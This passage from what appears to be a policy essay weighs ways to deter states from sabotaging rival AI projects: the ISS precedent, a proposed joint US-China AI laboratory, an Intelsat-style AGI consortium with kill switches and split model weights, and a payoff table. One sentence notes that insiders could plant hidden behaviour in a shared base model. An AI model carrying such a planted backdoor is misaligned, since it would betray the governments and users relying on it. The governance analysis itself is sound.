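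The International Space Station had to survive a break between its main partners. The United States, Russia, European countries, Japan and Canada share its crew quarters, power and research facilities, but each controls the modules it supplied and protects its own spacecraft designs. Russia has traditionally provided most of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, and the American side has provided most of the electricity.

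After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of its space agency, Roscosmos, publicly asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington ended cooperation. His successor said Russia would leave the station after 2024. But NASA and Roscosmos agreed to keep carrying each other's astronauts, and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. An attack on the station would have immediately endangered Russia's own crew and equipment, whatever happened to its property abroad.

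The station is an easy case, however, because neither side gains much military power from it. In the payoff model, L is close to zero, so even a small stake would be enough. The partnership also excluded a rival, China, which built its own station. American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merged laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so each country could have the best one without depriving the other. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models because either side could secretly keep a better one for itself. A joint laboratory avoids this problem only if it remains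 the best in the world.

The main advantage for deterrence is that both countries would already have the asset. B cannot freeze a model that is running on A's computers, so h hardly matters for models the laboratory has delivered. L also falls, because A shares in B's success. But the balance would then depend on inference compute, the chips that run finished models, so each side would have a reason to attack the other's chips. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split this compute roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times fewer chips could run 10,000 times fewer copies. Insiders could also plant hidden behaviour in the base model that both countries used.

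Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit, since the joint laboratory is meant for both sides to advance together. But the same leaks could help a secret national project, and if that project overtook the joint laboratory, the race would resume. Leaks to anyone else would be harmful, as Khan's theft from Urenco's subcontractor was. Bostrom similarly objects that staff at any international laboratory might steal a model before anyone had made it safe.

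The proposal would require both governments to put most of their AI money into one institution and to keep every other company from overtaking it. Extra money and regulatory support might not keep it ahead if Google or Anthropic kept competing. The American rules proposed in October 2026 would also ban investment in most joint ventures with Chinese AI developers. If the United States thought it was well ahead, it might see no need to give up its lead for an assurance.

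### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a useful model if governments want an international project to build AGI, but they do not claim that such a project is the right approach. They favour starting with a few allies and an interim agreement, since Intelsat's founders reached their first treaty just two years after the American law that authorised the project. MacAskill later offered a detailed plan, which he describes as work in progress, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

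The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which are those that stopped unauthorized training of the most advanced models and did not attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

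MacAskill would put half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would take at least six of the nine. These measures guard against an American takeover after the project succeeds. MacAskill does not specify how many founders would have to agree before using a kill switch. If one were enough, an attacker would need to hack or pressure only the weakest founder.

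Secrecy would be easier than in a joint laboratory with China, since five of the founders already share intelligence. The project would also appeal to partners because, as Bostrom notes, the United States would not automatically tax their profits the way it would tax an American company's.

The plan is more feasible than Goldstein and Salib's but would do less to restrain China. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes Washington would refuse, though he would encourage China to join later. China's free equity would be roughly 1%. Even if it bought the whole 23%, the founders would still have 67% of the votes and could outvote it on every major decision.

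In the payoff example, a 24% stake would deter China if China put the chance of being paid (h) above about 52% and its fear of American success stayed at 30. A monopoly led by the United States might well raise that fear, and if the fear doubled, a 24% stake would be too small even if payment were certain. If China refused to join and kept training advanced models, it would lose AI-related trade and have even less to lose from sabotage.

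### A package before and during a crisis

Suppose A and B combine several of these devices and apply them in both directions. A's state fund buys 20% of B's project in passive shares, and A gives up the right to sell or hedge them. A neutral custodian and shutdown keys protect the holding. A also places chips worth 10 in one of B's data centres, and an attack would destroy half of the chips. B spreads out its own equipment so that the attack lowers B's chance of success by 0.3 instead of 0.4. Current law would block much of this, so the example assumes that both governments have made exceptions.

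In calm times, A puts h at 80%. In a crisis, A fears B's success more, so L rises from 30 to 35. The two countries have already cut some of their trade, so A has less to lose if B identifies it, and R + T falls from 20 to 14. The devices keep h at 50%, but with ordinary shares it would fall to 10%. A weights the loss of its chips by the chance that it would otherwise keep them. The chance of identification stays at 30%.

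| Situation | Δp | L | h | c | R + T | A's gain from attacking | A's expected cost | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no stake | 0.4 | 30 | – | 1 | 20 | 12 | 7 | Attacks |
| Calm, with the package | 0.3 | 30 | 80% | 5 | 20 | 4.2 | 11 | Holds back |
| Crisis, 20% in ordinary shares | 0.4 | 35 | 10% | 1 | 14 | 13.2 | 5.2 | Attacks |
| Crisis, with the package | 0.3 | 35 | 50% | 3.5 | 14 | 7.5 | 7.7 | Holds back |
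| Severe crisis, with the package | 0.3 | 45 | 50% | 3.5 | 14 | 10.5 | 7.7 | Attacks |

The package deters A in the first crisis by a margin of only 0.2. A would attack if h fell to 40%, or if it had secretly hedged its shares. It would also attack if it could raise the damage back to 0.4 by triggering the shutdown switch, since its gain would then be 10. In the severe crisis, A's fear of B outweighs everything the package adds.

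Compared with ordinary shares, the package improves deterrence in the first crisis by 8.2. Spreading out B's equipment accounts for 3.3 of this, A's chips for 2.5 and the better protection of its shares for 2.4. B could spread out its equipment without A's agreement, and doing so would also help against attackers who own nothing in the project. But advocates of MAIM would warn that spreading it out could alarm A, which would raise L again.
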